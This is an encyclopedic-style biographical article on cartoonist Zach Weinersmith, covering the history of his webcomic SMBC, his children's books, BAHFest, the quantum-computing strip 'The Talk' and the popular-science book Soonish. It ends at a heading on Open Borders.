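# Zach Weinersmith: cartoonist of Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal and popular-science author

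## How Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal became a full-time career

Zach Weinersmith (born Zachary Alexander Weiner in 1982) is an American cartoonist and writer. He has drawn the webcomic *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal*, usually shortened to SMBC, since 2002, and publishes a new strip almost every day. He and his wife, the biologist Kelly Weinersmith, wrote the popular-science books *Soonish* (2017) and *A City on Mars* (2023). He also illustrated *Open Borders* (2019), the economist Bryan Caplan's case for free migration, and has written three children's books. He and Kelly, whose surname was Smith, combined their names when they married, so older strips and articles use the name Zach Weiner.

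SMBC is a gag strip. Each instalment is a self-contained joke, so a newcomer can start anywhere. Strips range from a single panel to ten or more. There is no regular cast, though God, aliens, superheroes and threatening robots turn up often, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Weinersmith, Zach*. The site's own description, reproduced in the fan-run SMBC Wiki's *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal*, is "a daily comic strip about life, philosophy, science, mathematics, and dirty jokes". The strip also has two extras that are easy to miss: hover text, which is a further line from the author that appears when the pointer rests on the comic, and a bonus panel with a second joke, which opens when the reader clicks a red button underneath.

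The bonus panel began in November 2006, when Weinersmith offered a rejected idea or an early sketch to anyone who voted for SMBC in an online poll of webcomics. The reward soon became a drawing of what happened after the day's joke, and in June 2008 a site redesign made it available to everyone through the red button. Fans still call it the "votey". According to SMBC Wiki, in 2015 and 2016 he drew hundreds of bonus panels for strips from 2002 to 2008, often to make fun of how poor the old comics were.

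### Two launches in 2002

The name *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* predates the current strip. In about 1998, when Weinersmith was in high school, a friend suggested that they make a comic together. Weinersmith built a website and, as he put it in Gear Live's *Q&A* (2009), "basically commandeered the whole thing". The title came from one of the friend's paintings, a black-and-white oil that the friend had sprayed neon orange after a disagreement with the teacher. That early comic was a three-panel strip about Weinersmith and his friends.

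He drew on and off through college. On 28 January 2002, while a student, he launched SMBC as a three-panel strip about the love lives and studies of a group of college students. That strip ended on 3 September. Two days later he began again under the same name with single-panel gags, which developed into the present strip.

He credited two models for the switch to single panels: *The Parking Lot Is Full*, a webcomic that had already ended, from which he took experimental captions and jokes that address the reader directly, and the British cartoonist Glen Baxter, whose understatement he copied. In 2009, he called the switch lucky because three-panel strips about roommates had since become a webcomics cliché, while good single-panel strips hardly existed. He may not have foreseen this in 2002. Multi-panel strips returned over the years, and the comic now uses both formats.

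### From film jobs to a living from comics

Weinersmith earned a degree in English literature from Pitzer College in California in 2003. He decided against graduate school and, since he lived near Los Angeles, went to work in film. He first worked as a production assistant at The Asylum, a low-budget studio that later made *Sharknado*. He told GeekDad in 2015 that the company was still trying to make good movies when he worked there. He moved on to better jobs and ended up at a talent agency, which he remembered as the most miserable job he had in film.

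Weinersmith has said more than once that he "started" drawing comics again to leave Los Angeles. This seems inconsistent with an archive that begins in 2002, so he probably means that he began to treat the strip as a possible job. In Things in Squares' *SMBC comic interview with Zach Weinersmith*, he dated that decision to around 2005, roughly when SMBC moved to daily updates.

A buyer who planned to demolish Weinersmith's apartment building at Hollywood and Vine had to pay the tenants to leave. His payment covered about six months of living costs, which allowed him to quit his job and draw the comic full-time. His accounts of the amount and date differ. In AiPT!'s *Science Cartoonist Series*, he said he received four or five thousand dollars in 2005, when he was 22. He told GeekDad it was five or six thousand, when he was 23. In the Gear Live interview, he mentioned only surprise income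 in 2006. He turned 23 in March 2005, so 2005 fits either age.

Weinersmith and his friends thought the strip then got worse. He was single and under no pressure, with one comic a day to draw. He told Gear Live that the jokes lost some of their rawness when he stopped working among strange people at an agency, and that with more time he overthought them, cramming so much into one panel that readers could not follow. His manager told him the same. When the money ran out, he took a job writing closed captions for television, watching odd programmes in a cubicle for eight hours a day, and he thought the comic improved. Eventually the website earned enough for him to leave that job too.

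The best estimate for Weinersmith's lasting move to full-time cartooning is 2007, but accounts differ. In Mad Art Lab's *Zach Weiner, 3/8th The Physicist You'll Ever Be*, he said he could just about support himself by around 2006. In *Zach Weinersmith Interview* (2017), he said "by 2007 or so". According to *Jokes for nerds*, a profile in the physics magazine Symmetry, he was still captioning around 2007 and quit that year. He told Things in Squares that SMBC took off in about 2008. The dates vary partly with what counts as a living. He told AiPT! that early on it meant 800 or 1,000 dollars a month and a diet of lentils, and that he was very happy. Several later accounts also leave out the captioning job, which makes two attempts at full-time cartooning look like one. The Gear Live interview from January 2009, the closest to the events, describes a failed first attempt funded by the buyout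 money and a successful second one funded by the site's own income.

With his days free again, he enrolled at San Jose State University, partly because he thought he needed the stress. He planned to study biochemistry but drifted into physics, which gave the strip many of its later subjects. When he was about three-eighths of the way through the degree, the comic was making significant money, and he dropped out to run the business.

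### Readers and income

SMBC began receiving recognition before it began making money. In 2003 it was nominated for short-form comic at the Web Cartoonists' Choice Awards, which webcomic artists gave to one another. It won for single-panel comic in 2006 and 2007 and received another nomination in 2008.

Weinersmith started without a marketing plan, but by 2009 SMBC's traffic had more than doubled in each of the previous two years. Most of the big webcomics served an existing community, such as gamers or manga fans, whose blogs sent them traffic. SMBC had no such community, but people could share its jokes without explaining a plot, and at that time about a fifth of its new traffic each month came from the link-sharing sites Reddit, Digg and StumbleUpon. Weinersmith also advertised on similar comics, and he estimated that one advertisement brought in between 3,000 and 6,000 regular readers.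 In later interviews he gave more of the credit for SMBC's growth to guest strips he drew for other cartoonists.

By 2011 Weinersmith could fill lecture rooms. The Tech's *Saturday Morning Breakfast at the 'Tute* (2011) describes a standing-room-only session at MIT, where he signed copies of *Save Yourself, Mammal!*, the first printed collection of the strip. Two months later he told about a hundred people at the University of Pennsylvania that he had "nothing really valuable to say that I haven't already monetized", according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Author and illustrator shows Penn students they are not too old for cartoons* (2011). A 2012 press report put the site's audience at a quarter of a million visitors a day. The author's note in NewSouth Books' *Augie and the Green Knight* gives the same figure and 300 million views a year. The note is publicity copy, but its two figures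 are compatible, since they work out to a little over three pages per reader per day.

Weinersmith told Things in Squares that a webcomic should make money through "diversification." His own income came from advertising, merchandise and Patreon, a service through which readers pledge small regular sums to an artist. To explain Patreon's appeal, he told GeekDad about a man at a convention who handed him a five-dollar bill and said, "I use AdBlock." Patreon let other readers give him money directly, as that man had. SMBC's current links page offers prints and books alongside a request to support the comic.

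Some of Weinersmith's books began as sales gimmicks. He abridged the whole Bible into a joke pocket book to help sell a larger book, and the abridgement outsold the larger book, he told Hickey (2018) in *Numlock Best of 2018*. He has since abridged science, Shakespeare's sonnets and the universe in the same way. He releases themed collections for existing readers independently because he finds they do better that way, and takes books with broader potential, like *Soonish*, to a trade publisher.

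Weinersmith spends most of his working day reading. In 2015 he aimed to write six jokes a day and finish reading three to five books a week. In 2017 he tried to draw eight strips a week to build up a reserve. A six-panel strip of people talking takes him perhaps an hour to draw. For years he used a blue pencil and a cheap black pen and coloured the scans in Photoshop, until hand cramps made him switch to a drawing tablet. The strip has no editor, but his wife and an assistant read the jokes beforehand and tell him which are bad.

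Weinersmith has changed his mind about whether the strip's range helps it. In 2009 he counted its breadth among its advantages. By 2013 he thought he could have had more readers by sticking to one subject, and in 2026 he said he might have had "a much more lucrative career if it were about something instead of everything". These views are compatible, because a joke that spreads easily does not necessarily bring back a reader who liked only its subject. He kept the strip broad because he expected to be bored by a narrower one. Its steady income has also paid for less certain projects. In C-VILLE Weekly's *Cartoonist Zach Weinersmith draws humor out of science*, he called the comic a "launch pad" that let him try "risky, crazy things" with his family provided for.

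### SMBC Theater and other collaborations

In 2009 Weinersmith founded SMBC Theater, a sketch-comedy channel on YouTube, with James Ashby, a friend since their teens. Lambiek's *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal by Zach Weiner* lists Marty Weiner as a third founder. Weinersmith and Ashby had tried to make films in their early twenties, without money or connections. Six years later Ashby finished a screenwriting degree at Carnegie Mellon and had some prize money, and Weinersmith had a small income from the comic. They spent the money "on sketches instead of health insurance", Ashby said in *An Interview with Zach Weinersmith and James Ashby of SMBC* (2013).

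They wrote by email and split the work about evenly. Every two weeks they went through a long list of ideas. One of them would turn an idea into half a page and pass it to the other, who added to it and sent it back. Then they argued for a week over the last line. The actors were volunteers, so casting depended partly on who was free.

Neither Weinersmith nor Ashby wanted to film the comic strip. Weinersmith reasoned that a cartoonist can control composition and timing exactly and a director cannot, but that a live actor can convey far more with a face than he could with a pen. Ashby said a comic captures one perfect moment, whereas a sketch depends on pacing and performance.

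By June 2013 the channel had almost 80,000 subscribers and more than 20 million views. By early 2018 new sketches had stopped, and it still had about 80,000 subscribers. The channel's largest production was *Starpocalypse*, a science-fiction series that fans paid for through a Kickstarter campaign in August 2011. In Ashby's summary, God is a space alien with a fetish for watching humans have sex and kill each other. Ashby promised the series for autumn 2013, but it came out on Christmas Day and reached YouTube in 2015.

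In the same years, Weinersmith wrote two longer webcomics for the artist Chris Jones. *Captain Stupendous* (2007–2008), which they first called *Captain Excelsior* and renamed for legal reasons, follows a recently divorced superhero. *Snowflakes*, which ended in 2013, takes place in an orphanage in the snow. His co-writer Ashby worked out the plots, and Weinersmith concentrated on the dialogue. He also hosted a science podcast, *The Weekly Weinersmith*, with Kelly Weinersmith from 2011 until 2013 or 2014.

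### Books for children

*Augie and the Green Knight* (2015) retells *Sir Gawain and the Green Knight*, the medieval romance in which a green giant challenges King Arthur's court. Weinersmith's version gives the giant's side of the story and adds Augie, a girl who knows a lot of biology and mathematics and has to save a knight from death. The French cartoonist Boulet painted the illustrations. Weinersmith asked for $30,000 on Kickstarter in 2014. He raised more than $200,000 in under six days, according to ComicsAlliance, and finished with $384,410.

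In a statement that Laughing Squid reprinted, he told backers that his daughter's birth had made him notice how few adventure books have girls in the lead who are "smart, and scientific, and (here's the crucial thing) risk-taking". Her birth explains the campaign better than it explains the manuscript, which he told GeekDad he had written in 2012, before she was born. Part of the money went into gold inlay and a mathematical appendix on a plot point, both of which he thought too risky for a traditional publisher. He also wanted the book to be somewhat hard. His favourite children's author, T. H. White, used the proper medieval terms for the parts of a castle and left readers to work them out, which Weinersmith thinks children can do perfectly well.

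Weinersmith worked with Boulet again on *Bea Wolf* (2023), a graphic novel based on *Beowulf*. A gang of children defends a tree house against a joyless neighbour who can turn children into grown-ups by touching them. The SF Encyclopedia entry confuses the book with *Augie* and describes it as a retelling of *Sir Gawain*. *Bea Wolf* sold better than Weinersmith expected, and publishers were willing to hear more ideas.

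*Sawyer Lee and the Quest to Just Stay Home* (2026) is an illustrated novel about an unmotivated eleven-year-old and the mystery at his town's gourd festival that gets him off the couch. Weinersmith described its origins in *Zach Weinersmith*, a 2026 interview on the library podcast Circulating Ideas. He had pitched a farce in the style of P. G. Wodehouse, with a child version of Bertie Wooster, Wodehouse's idle and dim young gentleman. Calista Brill, the first person to hear the pitch, was put off by a boy who is carefree because he is rich. So Weinersmith read Epicurus and Buddhist scripture and made Sawyer a philosopher of sorts, who has seen through ambition early and opted out. A later editor, Wes Adams, pointed out that nearly every hero in books for this age group is trying to achieve something, which Weinersmith hadn't noticed. He then added a list of things Sawyer refuses to do,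 taken largely from his daughter's account of the fantasy novels she reads.

The drawings went in last. Weinersmith wanted them to contradict or overstate the text, and they also saved words. For example, a picture of an ice-cream man throwing popsicles at children replaced a page describing the man's breakdown.

In the same interview he placed comics "halfway between film and prose". Readers take in text one word at a time, which works well for a sentence that ends unexpectedly but badly for a fight. Two wrestlers do about four things at once, and a picture can show all four. A comic can also combine a character's inner voice, as in a novel, with the outside view of a camera, though it does each less fully than a novel or film would. He thinks film handles narration poorly, so adaptations of Wodehouse lose the narrator who undercuts the action. He still ranks prose books highest, because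 they take over the reader's internal monologue. He had not known that editors expect mostly dialogue in a graphic novel, and *Bea Wolf* relies on the inner voice more than they usually like.

Weinersmith was working on sequels to both of his recent books. He was writing battle scenes for a second *Bea Wolf*, with no release date given, and had started another Sawyer Lee story, which he hoped would be "14% more ridiculous" than the first. He said that plotting at Wodehouse's level of complexity was horrible, but that he was delighted once he had done it.

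## Science, economics, philosophy and AI in the comic strip

Weinersmith described the early years of *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* to Symmetry as "straight comedy". Around 2007, while he was still captioning television programmes, he suddenly wanted to understand how DNA works. He bought a stack of textbooks, read them in his spare time and began to put what he learned into the strip. This was a relief, because he finds it much easier to talk about things than to be funny.

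He continued the habit with an unfinished physics degree at San Jose State University. He jokes that three-eighths of a degree is probably the perfect amount, because anyone who says three things about a topic gets credit for knowing the rest. He also says, "Right when I'm learning something, I have all these hilarious ideas," and thinks experts lose this. He didn't say why, but newcomers probably notice assumptions that specialists no longer notice.

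Weinersmith calls himself a slow learner who works twice as hard. Much of the strip's material on university life comes from Kelly Weinersmith's troubles as an academic biologist.

### Pushing a principle too far

SF Encyclopedia lists economics, linguistics, philosophy, physics, psychology, religion and sex among the strip's subjects, and notes that many strips are thought experiments, imagined cases that test what a principle implies. Weinersmith usually takes a principle that specialists accept within limits and applies it to ordinary life without those limits, reaching a conclusion that follows from the principle but is absurd.

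Philosophers use the strip's method seriously when they reject a principle because it has absurd consequences. The method also suits economics, whose models often assume that people weigh costs against benefits. This assumption works fairly well for the price of flour but sounds monstrous when applied to family relationships.

One of his best-known strips applies the method to evolutionary biology. A scientist argues that babies are shaped like footballs so that adults can punt them over mountains, and concludes that people should do so. The argument starts from a respectable idea, and each step seems more credible because of the one before. Mixing genes with more distant groups can help a population, but mountains prevent it. A baby that flies well could cross them and later have children in the next valley, so natural selection should favour aerodynamic babies.

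In many other strips, God, an alien or an AI tells humans something unwelcome about their place in the universe. Although God appears often, Weinersmith said in a 2009 interview that he was "probably" agnostic, and he called his philosophy "pragmatic". He was unwilling to call himself an atheist but thought he almost certainly behaved like one.

SF Encyclopedia compares the strip's range to that of *xkcd*, the stick-figure webcomic that Randall Munroe has drawn since 2005, and finds that SMBC can be darker. Both cartoonists write for readers who enjoy mathematics and science. Weinersmith needs many more premises because he usually publishes seven comics a week to Munroe's three.

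### "The Talk"

On 14 December 2016 Weinersmith published "The Talk", a 62-panel strip about quantum computing that he made with the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The physicist Sean Carroll had introduced them for a different reason. Aaronson wrote in his blog post *THE TALK* that the premise was all Weinersmith's. Aaronson drafted some dialogue, and Weinersmith improved it and drew the strip. Aaronson said Weinersmith did almost all the work, but the physics matches what Aaronson had been telling his blog's readers for years.

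In one strip, a mother sits her son down for the awkward talk parents give about sex, except that the subject is quantum computing. The science is accurate, even in the innuendo. The dirty joke "It's not the size that matters. It's the rotation through complex vector space" reflects the fact that a physical system of any size can, in principle, show quantum interference if it is isolated well enough from its surroundings. Aaronson confirmed this to a puzzled reader.

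The mother corrects a popular error, which Aaronson later explained at length in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?* An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. Popular articles often describe a quantum bit, or qubit, as both at once, and conclude that a quantum computer tries every possible answer at the same time. Such a machine would quickly solve the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. Almost all experts believe that quantum computers cannot solve it quickly.

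The error shows up when someone reads the output. A person who measures an equal superposition of all possible answers sees just one of them, at random. With *n* qubits there are 2ⁿ possible answers, so if only one is right, the chance of seeing it is 1 in 2ⁿ, the same as by guessing.

In the strip, the mother says that superposition means neither "and" nor "or". It is a combination in which each possible outcome has a number, called its amplitude. Physicists write the state of a single qubit as *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩. The probability of reading 0 is |*a*|² and of reading 1 is |*b*|², and the two add up to 1. Probabilities are never negative, so an extra way of reaching an outcome can only make it more likely. But amplitudes can be negative or complex, so two ways of reaching the same outcome can cancel each other, which is called interference.

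A small calculation shows the difference. A standard operation called the Hadamard gate turns a qubit that is definitely 0 into one with amplitude 1/√2 for 0 and 1/√2 for 1. Anyone who looks at this point sees 0 or 1 with equal chance, as with a coin toss. The same gate turns a definite 1 into amplitudes of 1/√2 for 0 and −1/√2 for 1. Suppose that nobody looks and the gate acts a second time. The qubit can now reach 1 in two ways:

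- through 0, with amplitude 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2
- through 1, with amplitude 1/√2 × (−1/√2) = −1/2

The contributions from the two ways of reaching 1 add up to zero, while the two ways of reaching 0 contribute 1/2 each, for a total of 1, so the answer is always 0. A coin, by contrast, is as random after two tosses as after one.

A useful quantum algorithm does this on a large scale. The mother says the idea is to "choreograph a pattern of interference" in which the paths to each wrong answer cancel and the paths to the right answer reinforce each other. The programmer has to do this without already knowing the answer. According to another panel, people know how to do it only for a few special problems. The most famous is factoring large numbers, which Peter Shor solved in 1994 and which would break much of the encryption used online. Aaronson wrote in 2018 that there was no evidence of anything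 better than roughly a square-root speedup for the travelling salesman problem. With that speedup, a search that took a million steps would still take about a thousand.

The strip ends with technology magazines, which stand in for the dirty magazines a boy might find if his parents never talked to him about sex. One headline reads "Quantum computing and consciousness are both weird and therefore equivalent." Weinersmith wrote the headlines, and Aaronson approved them. Aaronson was happy to mock people who use the mystery of quantum mechanics to sell ideas about consciousness, or vice versa, but he didn't want readers to think he dismissed every link between the two. He had written an 85-page essay on the question.

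Physicists and programmers liked the strip, though some raised objections. In *QM Humor*, a forum thread that collinsmark started the day the strip came out, one reader objected to the mother's statement that quantum mechanics is "a certain generalization of probability". The reader argued that probabilities in quantum mechanics are ordinary probabilities and that amplitudes are not probabilities. That is true of the numbers at the end of the calculation, but the mother's phrase is still a fair description of the rules, since ordinary probabilities must add up to 1 and amplitudes must have squares that add up to 1. Another reader, tjackson2112, complained in *The Talk* that the strip stops just before it shows how to do a useful computation. The strip does explain the principle, but it doesn't work through an algorithm.

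The length of "The Talk" was a more serious problem. A journalist commenting on Aaronson's blog said that the strip was too long to sustain its joke, and that this showed why writers resort to short but wrong explanations. An exchange in February 2018 supports the journalist's point. The columnist Vivek Wadhwa had written in *The Washington Post* that quantum computing was like opening a combination lock by trying every number simultaneously. Aaronson criticized the column in detail in *Review of Vivek Wadhwa's Washington Post column on quantum computing*, and a reader sent Wadhwa a link to the comic. Wadhwa replied that it didn't help and asked for one or two sentences that a child could understand. Also in 2018, perhaps in the same month, a Twitter user called the comic the best explanation for non-professionals he had ever found. Most of the recorded praise comes from people who already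 followed the subject, so it is weak evidence of how well the strip teaches beginners.

"The Talk" also touches on philosophy, in an exchange about whether to "put complex numbers in our ontologies" (accounts of what exists). A physicist took this up in 4gravitons' *Have You Given Your Kids “The Talk”?* (2016). He argued that people who expect words to describe the world see mathematics as one tool among others and find its success in physics miraculous. He sees mathematics as the collection of all the ways people have found to state things precisely, so he thinks its appearance in an exact description of nature should surprise nobody. When a commenter objected that anyone can read a formula aloud in words, the physicist agreed but answered that the words still depend on the precision mathematicians built into the formula. He thought philosophical work on ontology had some use, but that people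 who give up mathematics for it make their task harder.

### A festival of bad theories

The strip about aerodynamic babies ended with the scientist winning a figure of a doubtful-looking Charles Darwin as an award, according to Blast Magazine. In *Zach Weinersmith (Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal)*, a post for the comics site GoComics, Weinersmith recalled that he then asked on Facebook, half seriously, whether anyone would attend a real event like the one in the strip. He expected 30 or 40 people, but more than 1,000 came to the first Festival of Bad Ad Hoc Hypotheses (BAHFest) at MIT in October 2013.

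Weinersmith presented the baby theory himself, but he replaced drop-kicking with a catapult because he thought that drop-kicking might upset "an audience of semi-normal people" and would be hard to put on slides. He had also collected more evidence, which he went through again for Mother Jones' *Baby Catapulting and Other Batshit Hypotheses That Teach You How Science Works* (2014). He noted that babies are largely hairless, which reduces drag, that they close their mouths when someone blows on their faces, and that they enjoy being spun in the air. He also argued that the makers of the Nazca lines, the enormous ancient drawings in the Peruvian desert, must have meant them to calm babies in flight, because the drawings are simple, cute and hard to see from the ground.

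The organisers of the 2014 BAHFest in San Francisco chose six finalists from hundreds of submissions, according to the magazine GOOD. The judges included working scientists, and the winner received $500 and a statuette of Darwin shrugging. At MIT the following year, four judges marked each speaker's science, performance and ability to defend the thesis under questioning, according to The Tech's *Stand-up comedy and science collide at BAHFest* (2015). Speakers had to keep a straight face. "It's not stand-up; it's play-acting," Weinersmith told Symmetry, and he advised them to take the jokes out and let the talk itself be the joke.

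The first winner, Tomer Ullman, began with a real 2012 Oxford study in which people who heard babies crying did better at a whack-a-mole game. He concluded that babies cry to make the warriors carrying them into battle fight harder. Metro's *BAHfest debates the finer points of some creative science* gives the argument in detail. Science Friday's *Festival of Fake Hypotheses Generates Real Laughs* (2015) features another speaker, Sarah Hird, who used graphs and equations to argue that sleep evolved to give animals a rest from self-loathing. Michael Anderson, a lawyer who learned his jargon from Wikipedia, explained middle-aged men's belly fat as a flotation device for families caught in Mesopotamian floods.

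An ad hoc hypothesis is one invented to fit facts already known. Evolutionary explanations are especially easy to invent this way. A theorist picks a trait, imagines a problem it might have solved for distant ancestors, and concludes that natural selection produced the trait for that purpose. Critics call the results just-so stories, after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. The explanation seems convincing because the trait fits the problem, but the theorist chose the problem to fit. A serious hypothesis also has to predict something that could turn out false. Most of Weinersmith's facts about babies are true, but each has a more ordinary explanation, and he looked for them after he had the theory.

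Speakers can also mislead by leaving things out. Weinersmith once asked a participant about a graph showing obesity rising with the length of a country's roads. The participant answered, "Nothing that I left in is not true."

Weinersmith told Mother Jones that he was not "actively trying to make fun of" evolutionary psychology, which explains present behaviour by the pressures our ancestors faced. He chose evolution because everyone understands biology at some level, and he found it hard to imagine a funny fake talk about chemistry. The satire still applies to anyone who explains behaviour this way, whether or not they work in the field. In the Language Log post *BAHfest*, a linguist joked that his discipline had a natural advantage in the contest, but that researchers had already proposed some of the most promising bad theories without obvious satirical intent.

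The festival later moved beyond evolution. James Propp, a mathematician, won at MIT in 2017 by arguing that gravity briefly reversed 65 million years ago. In his account, animals fell upwards and then back down, and dinosaurs died on landing while cat-sized animals could survive. He supported the claim about cat-sized animals with a study of cats that had fallen from New York high-rises. He proposed dark energy as the cause because scientists know almost nothing about it, which made the theory "100 percent consistent with our state of ignorance". By 2018 the statuette showed Hennig Brand, the alchemist who discovered phosphorus by boiling urine, and there was a separate prize for the best manipulation of data.

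Some participants see a purpose in the festival. Propp thought it important to have a place for "bad science that says that it's bad science", and Anderson hoped to challenge scientific orthodoxy. Weinersmith disagrees. He said in WGBH's *MIT Hosts Festival for Fake Science* (2017) that it would "never be our intention to have any higher purpose", though people kept suggesting ways to make the event more educational. He and Kelly have a polite running argument about this. He told Hickey that a lesson is not always the best way to get people interested in science, and that pure comedy makes a better show and may also do more for science. He does care what audiences learn, and has complained that the public imagines scientists digging up conclusions like gold nuggets, when interpreting data is messy.

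### Comics that teach directly

Weinersmith has also made comics intended mainly to teach. *Laws and Sausages* (2018–2019) explained American government. He wrote it with his older brother Greg Weiner, a political scientist, and Dennis Culver drew it. Weinersmith told Hickey that he helped with the writing but Greg was "the one who knows it all". He described Greg as a "process conservative", someone who cares above all about institutions and norms, and said Greg had worried about them under Obama, before Donald Trump's presidency made the worry common.

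One of its subjects was the president's power to wage war, and how far practice under Truman and Johnson had moved from what the founders wrote. The brothers aimed to be non-partisan. Weinersmith wanted readers of any political view to "argue about the right thing", and to know some of the history when they appealed to it. He was a little sceptical of the common complaint that Americans know nothing about civics, and he valued humility in political argument more than civility.

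In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Weinersmith illustrated *A Comic Strip Tour of the Wild World of Pandemic Modeling* for the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight. The comic explains how researchers model the spread of a disease.

### AI as a running joke

AI is now a frequent subject of the strip, even apart from its threatening robots. Weinersmith tagged at least five strips "ai" in the 25 days from 27 September to 21 October 2026, about one in five at his daily pace.

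Their hover texts vary in subject. In *Paradox*, Weinersmith says he has been "siding with machines since well before they were about to annihilate us". For *Future* he wrote, "The real question is how long until each of these can be one-shotted", using slang for an AI completing a task at the first attempt. The text for *Reactions* is about people: "Meanwhile the Engineers are just lighting themselves on fire to see what happens." For *Break*, he says he will have the last panel inscribed on his tombstone. AI may also have inspired *Scratchpad*, a strip from 13 September tagged "philosophy", where he remarks that he never thought "software would ruin a philosophy problem".

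These lines are poor evidence of what Weinersmith thinks about AI. The hover text of *Prompt* begins "Back when I was in art school", but he has a degree in English literature and left one in physics unfinished, so the "I" of a hover text can be a character. Even when the "I" is Weinersmith, a joke about annihilation may express fear of AI, make fun of people who fear it, or use a familiar plot.

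Direct statements by Weinersmith on the risks of advanced AI are hard to find. He has mostly joked about AI, and the jokes can't be taken as his stated position. Science Friday has published an article by both Weinersmiths on the narrower topic of how people interact with robots. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with a strong interest in threats to human survival, he discussed whether settling Mars would protect humanity from catastrophe, giving nuclear war, an asteroid and climate change as examples.

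## Soonish and Open Borders: explaining technology and arguing for free migration

Weinersmith told Smithsonian magazine that he first imagined *Soonish* as a book for "a precocious 15 year old". The interview with both authors, *Ten Technologies That Will Change Our Lives, Soonish*, dates from the day before the book came out in October 2017. Before they had children, he and Kelly liked to walk around telling each other what they had just learned. They rarely took these walks after their daughter was born, and the book gave them a reason to keep reading outside their own fields.

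*Soonish* covers ten technologies: cheap access to space, asteroid mining, fusion power, programmable matter (materials that change shape or function on command), robotic construction, augmented reality, synthetic biology, precision medicine, organ printing and brain-computer interfaces. According to Library Journal, the chapters run from the physically largest technology to the smallest, not by importance or feasibility.

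A chapter explains how the technology would work, how far researchers have got and what stands in their way. It ends with what could go wrong and how success might change the world. Weinersmith thinks that knowing the obstacles makes people more hopeful, because those who can see the small steps have less reason to be disappointed. He told Smithsonian magazine that people who ask where their flying car is already have planes, helicopters and autogyros, and really want a car that runs on "impossible physics".

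Both Weinersmiths researched and wrote *Soonish*, and Zach drew the cartoons. Kelly conducted the interviews for the chapter on brain-computer interfaces. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of sources, because Zach disliked popular science that reads as if its authors had looked at a couple of Wikipedia articles. They also edited each other's writing. Kelly fixes bad writing when she finds it, but Zach gets angry, and he told Hickey he had to learn not to be "literally mad at your wife about a paragraph". In C-VILLE Weekly, he advised people explaining science to "remember what was difficult to understand in the first place".

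### Getting to space cheaply

The chapter on cheap access to space covers several unrelated machines. A rocket has to carry its own propellant, and much of that propellant is used to lift the rest. Reaching low orbit takes a total change in speed of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. If the exhaust leaves at 3.3 kilometres per second, a single-stage rocket must weigh about 17 times as much with propellant as without it. Propellant then makes up about 94 per cent of the weight at lift-off, leaving about 6 per cent for the tanks, engines and cargo.

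Propellant is cheap compared with the rocket, so reusing the rocket saves a lot of money. Weinersmith gave this as an example of what a book can do that a video can't. Many people had watched a SpaceX booster land, but a book could explain the physics and economics of "why that changes everything".

The chapter also considers giant guns, which leave most of the propellant on the ground. But a shell that reaches 8 kilometres per second in a barrel one kilometre long undergoes more than 3,000 times the acceleration of gravity, which would kill any passenger and wreck most cargo.

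A space elevator would avoid both problems. A cable about 100,000 kilometres long would rise from the ground to far beyond the height at which satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. The outward pull on its far end would hold it taut, and vehicles could climb it without carrying propellant. But nobody has a strong enough material. Carbon nanotubes had looked promising for about 15 years but had not yet proved suitable, according to The Space Review's article on *Soonish*. Kelly expected that a suitable cable would more likely come from a company trying to improve bulletproof vests than from NASA. The cable would also be vulnerable to being cut, and the book's cover shows a spaceship approaching it with a giant pair of scissors.

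The Space Review found it odd that the chapter had so little on SpaceX's reusable rockets, the one approach already showing results. It also questioned the Weinersmiths' decision to move space-based solar power to an appendix called the "Graveyard of Lost Chapters", although it needs fewer new inventions than a space elevator. Their decision is defensible, though. They judged solar power from space "undesirable even under its most ideal conditions", because panels on the ground are cheaper, whereas a space elevator would be very useful if it worked, though it may be impossible.

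### Fusion and brain implants since the book

The Weinersmiths chose not to give dates for the ten technologies, since many of them needed a breakthrough that might never come. Zach did make one forecast, telling Smithsonian magazine that there would be new developments but that the basic physics problems would almost certainly remain ten years later, in October 2027.

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, which must be extremely hot or tightly squeezed to overcome their repulsion. The book's projects include MagLIF at Sandia National Laboratories, according to a reader's summary also titled *Soonish*. MagLIF uses a magnetic field to crush a small metal cylinder of fuel. In the best-known advance since then, the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a target in December 2022 and got 3.15 megajoules out.

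Do the Math's *Fusion Foolery* (2023) accepts that this was a real breakthrough but objects to the comparison because it leaves out the energy needed to make the laser light. The blogger had once used a laser that drew 5 kilowatts of electricity and delivered 2 watts of light, an efficiency of 0.04 per cent. The ignition facility's lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules for the 2022 shot, and the fusion released about 1 per cent of that amount. A power station would have to produce more energy than it used, many times a minute. The result fits Weinersmith's forecast that there would be progress but the main problem would remain unsolved.

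Researchers working on brain-computer interfaces expected much more from them than the devices have achieved. Kelly asked the neuroscientist Gerwin Schalk about the future of the field, expecting to hear about help for disabled people. He told her that everyone would eventually load their brains onto the cloud and become one connected mind, which sounded horrible to her. She asked her other interviewees about this, and they all thought people would probably be able to load their brains into a computer.

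So far, patients have received something closer to what Kelly expected. Regalado, in *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse*, described a man paralysed from the neck down who moves a cursor by thinking. He was one of more than 20 people in the BrainGate trials, in which surgeons insert silicon probes the size of a baby aspirin into the brain. An undated newsletter interview with an investor, *Why Brain-Computer Interfaces Belong in the Future of Work Conversation*, calls the most sophisticated devices "still largely clinical". The interview is weak evidence of their exact state in 2026, but it is consistent with the trials.

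The publisher, Penguin Random House, calls *Soonish* an instant New York Times bestseller and lists it as a best science book of the year in both *The Wall Street Journal* and *Popular Science*. Kirkus Reviews praised its explanations of the "crushing difficulties" and thought that readers who could tolerate the jokes would be glad they had. The Space Review found some of the humour juvenile, especially the jokes about an asteroid expert called Martin Elvis. *The Future of the Future*, a review in the Washington Free Beacon, offered a principle for judging predictions about technology: "The flagship is not the fleet", meaning that the admirable use that sells a technology is rarely its most common one.

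### How Weinersmith came to draw *Open Borders*

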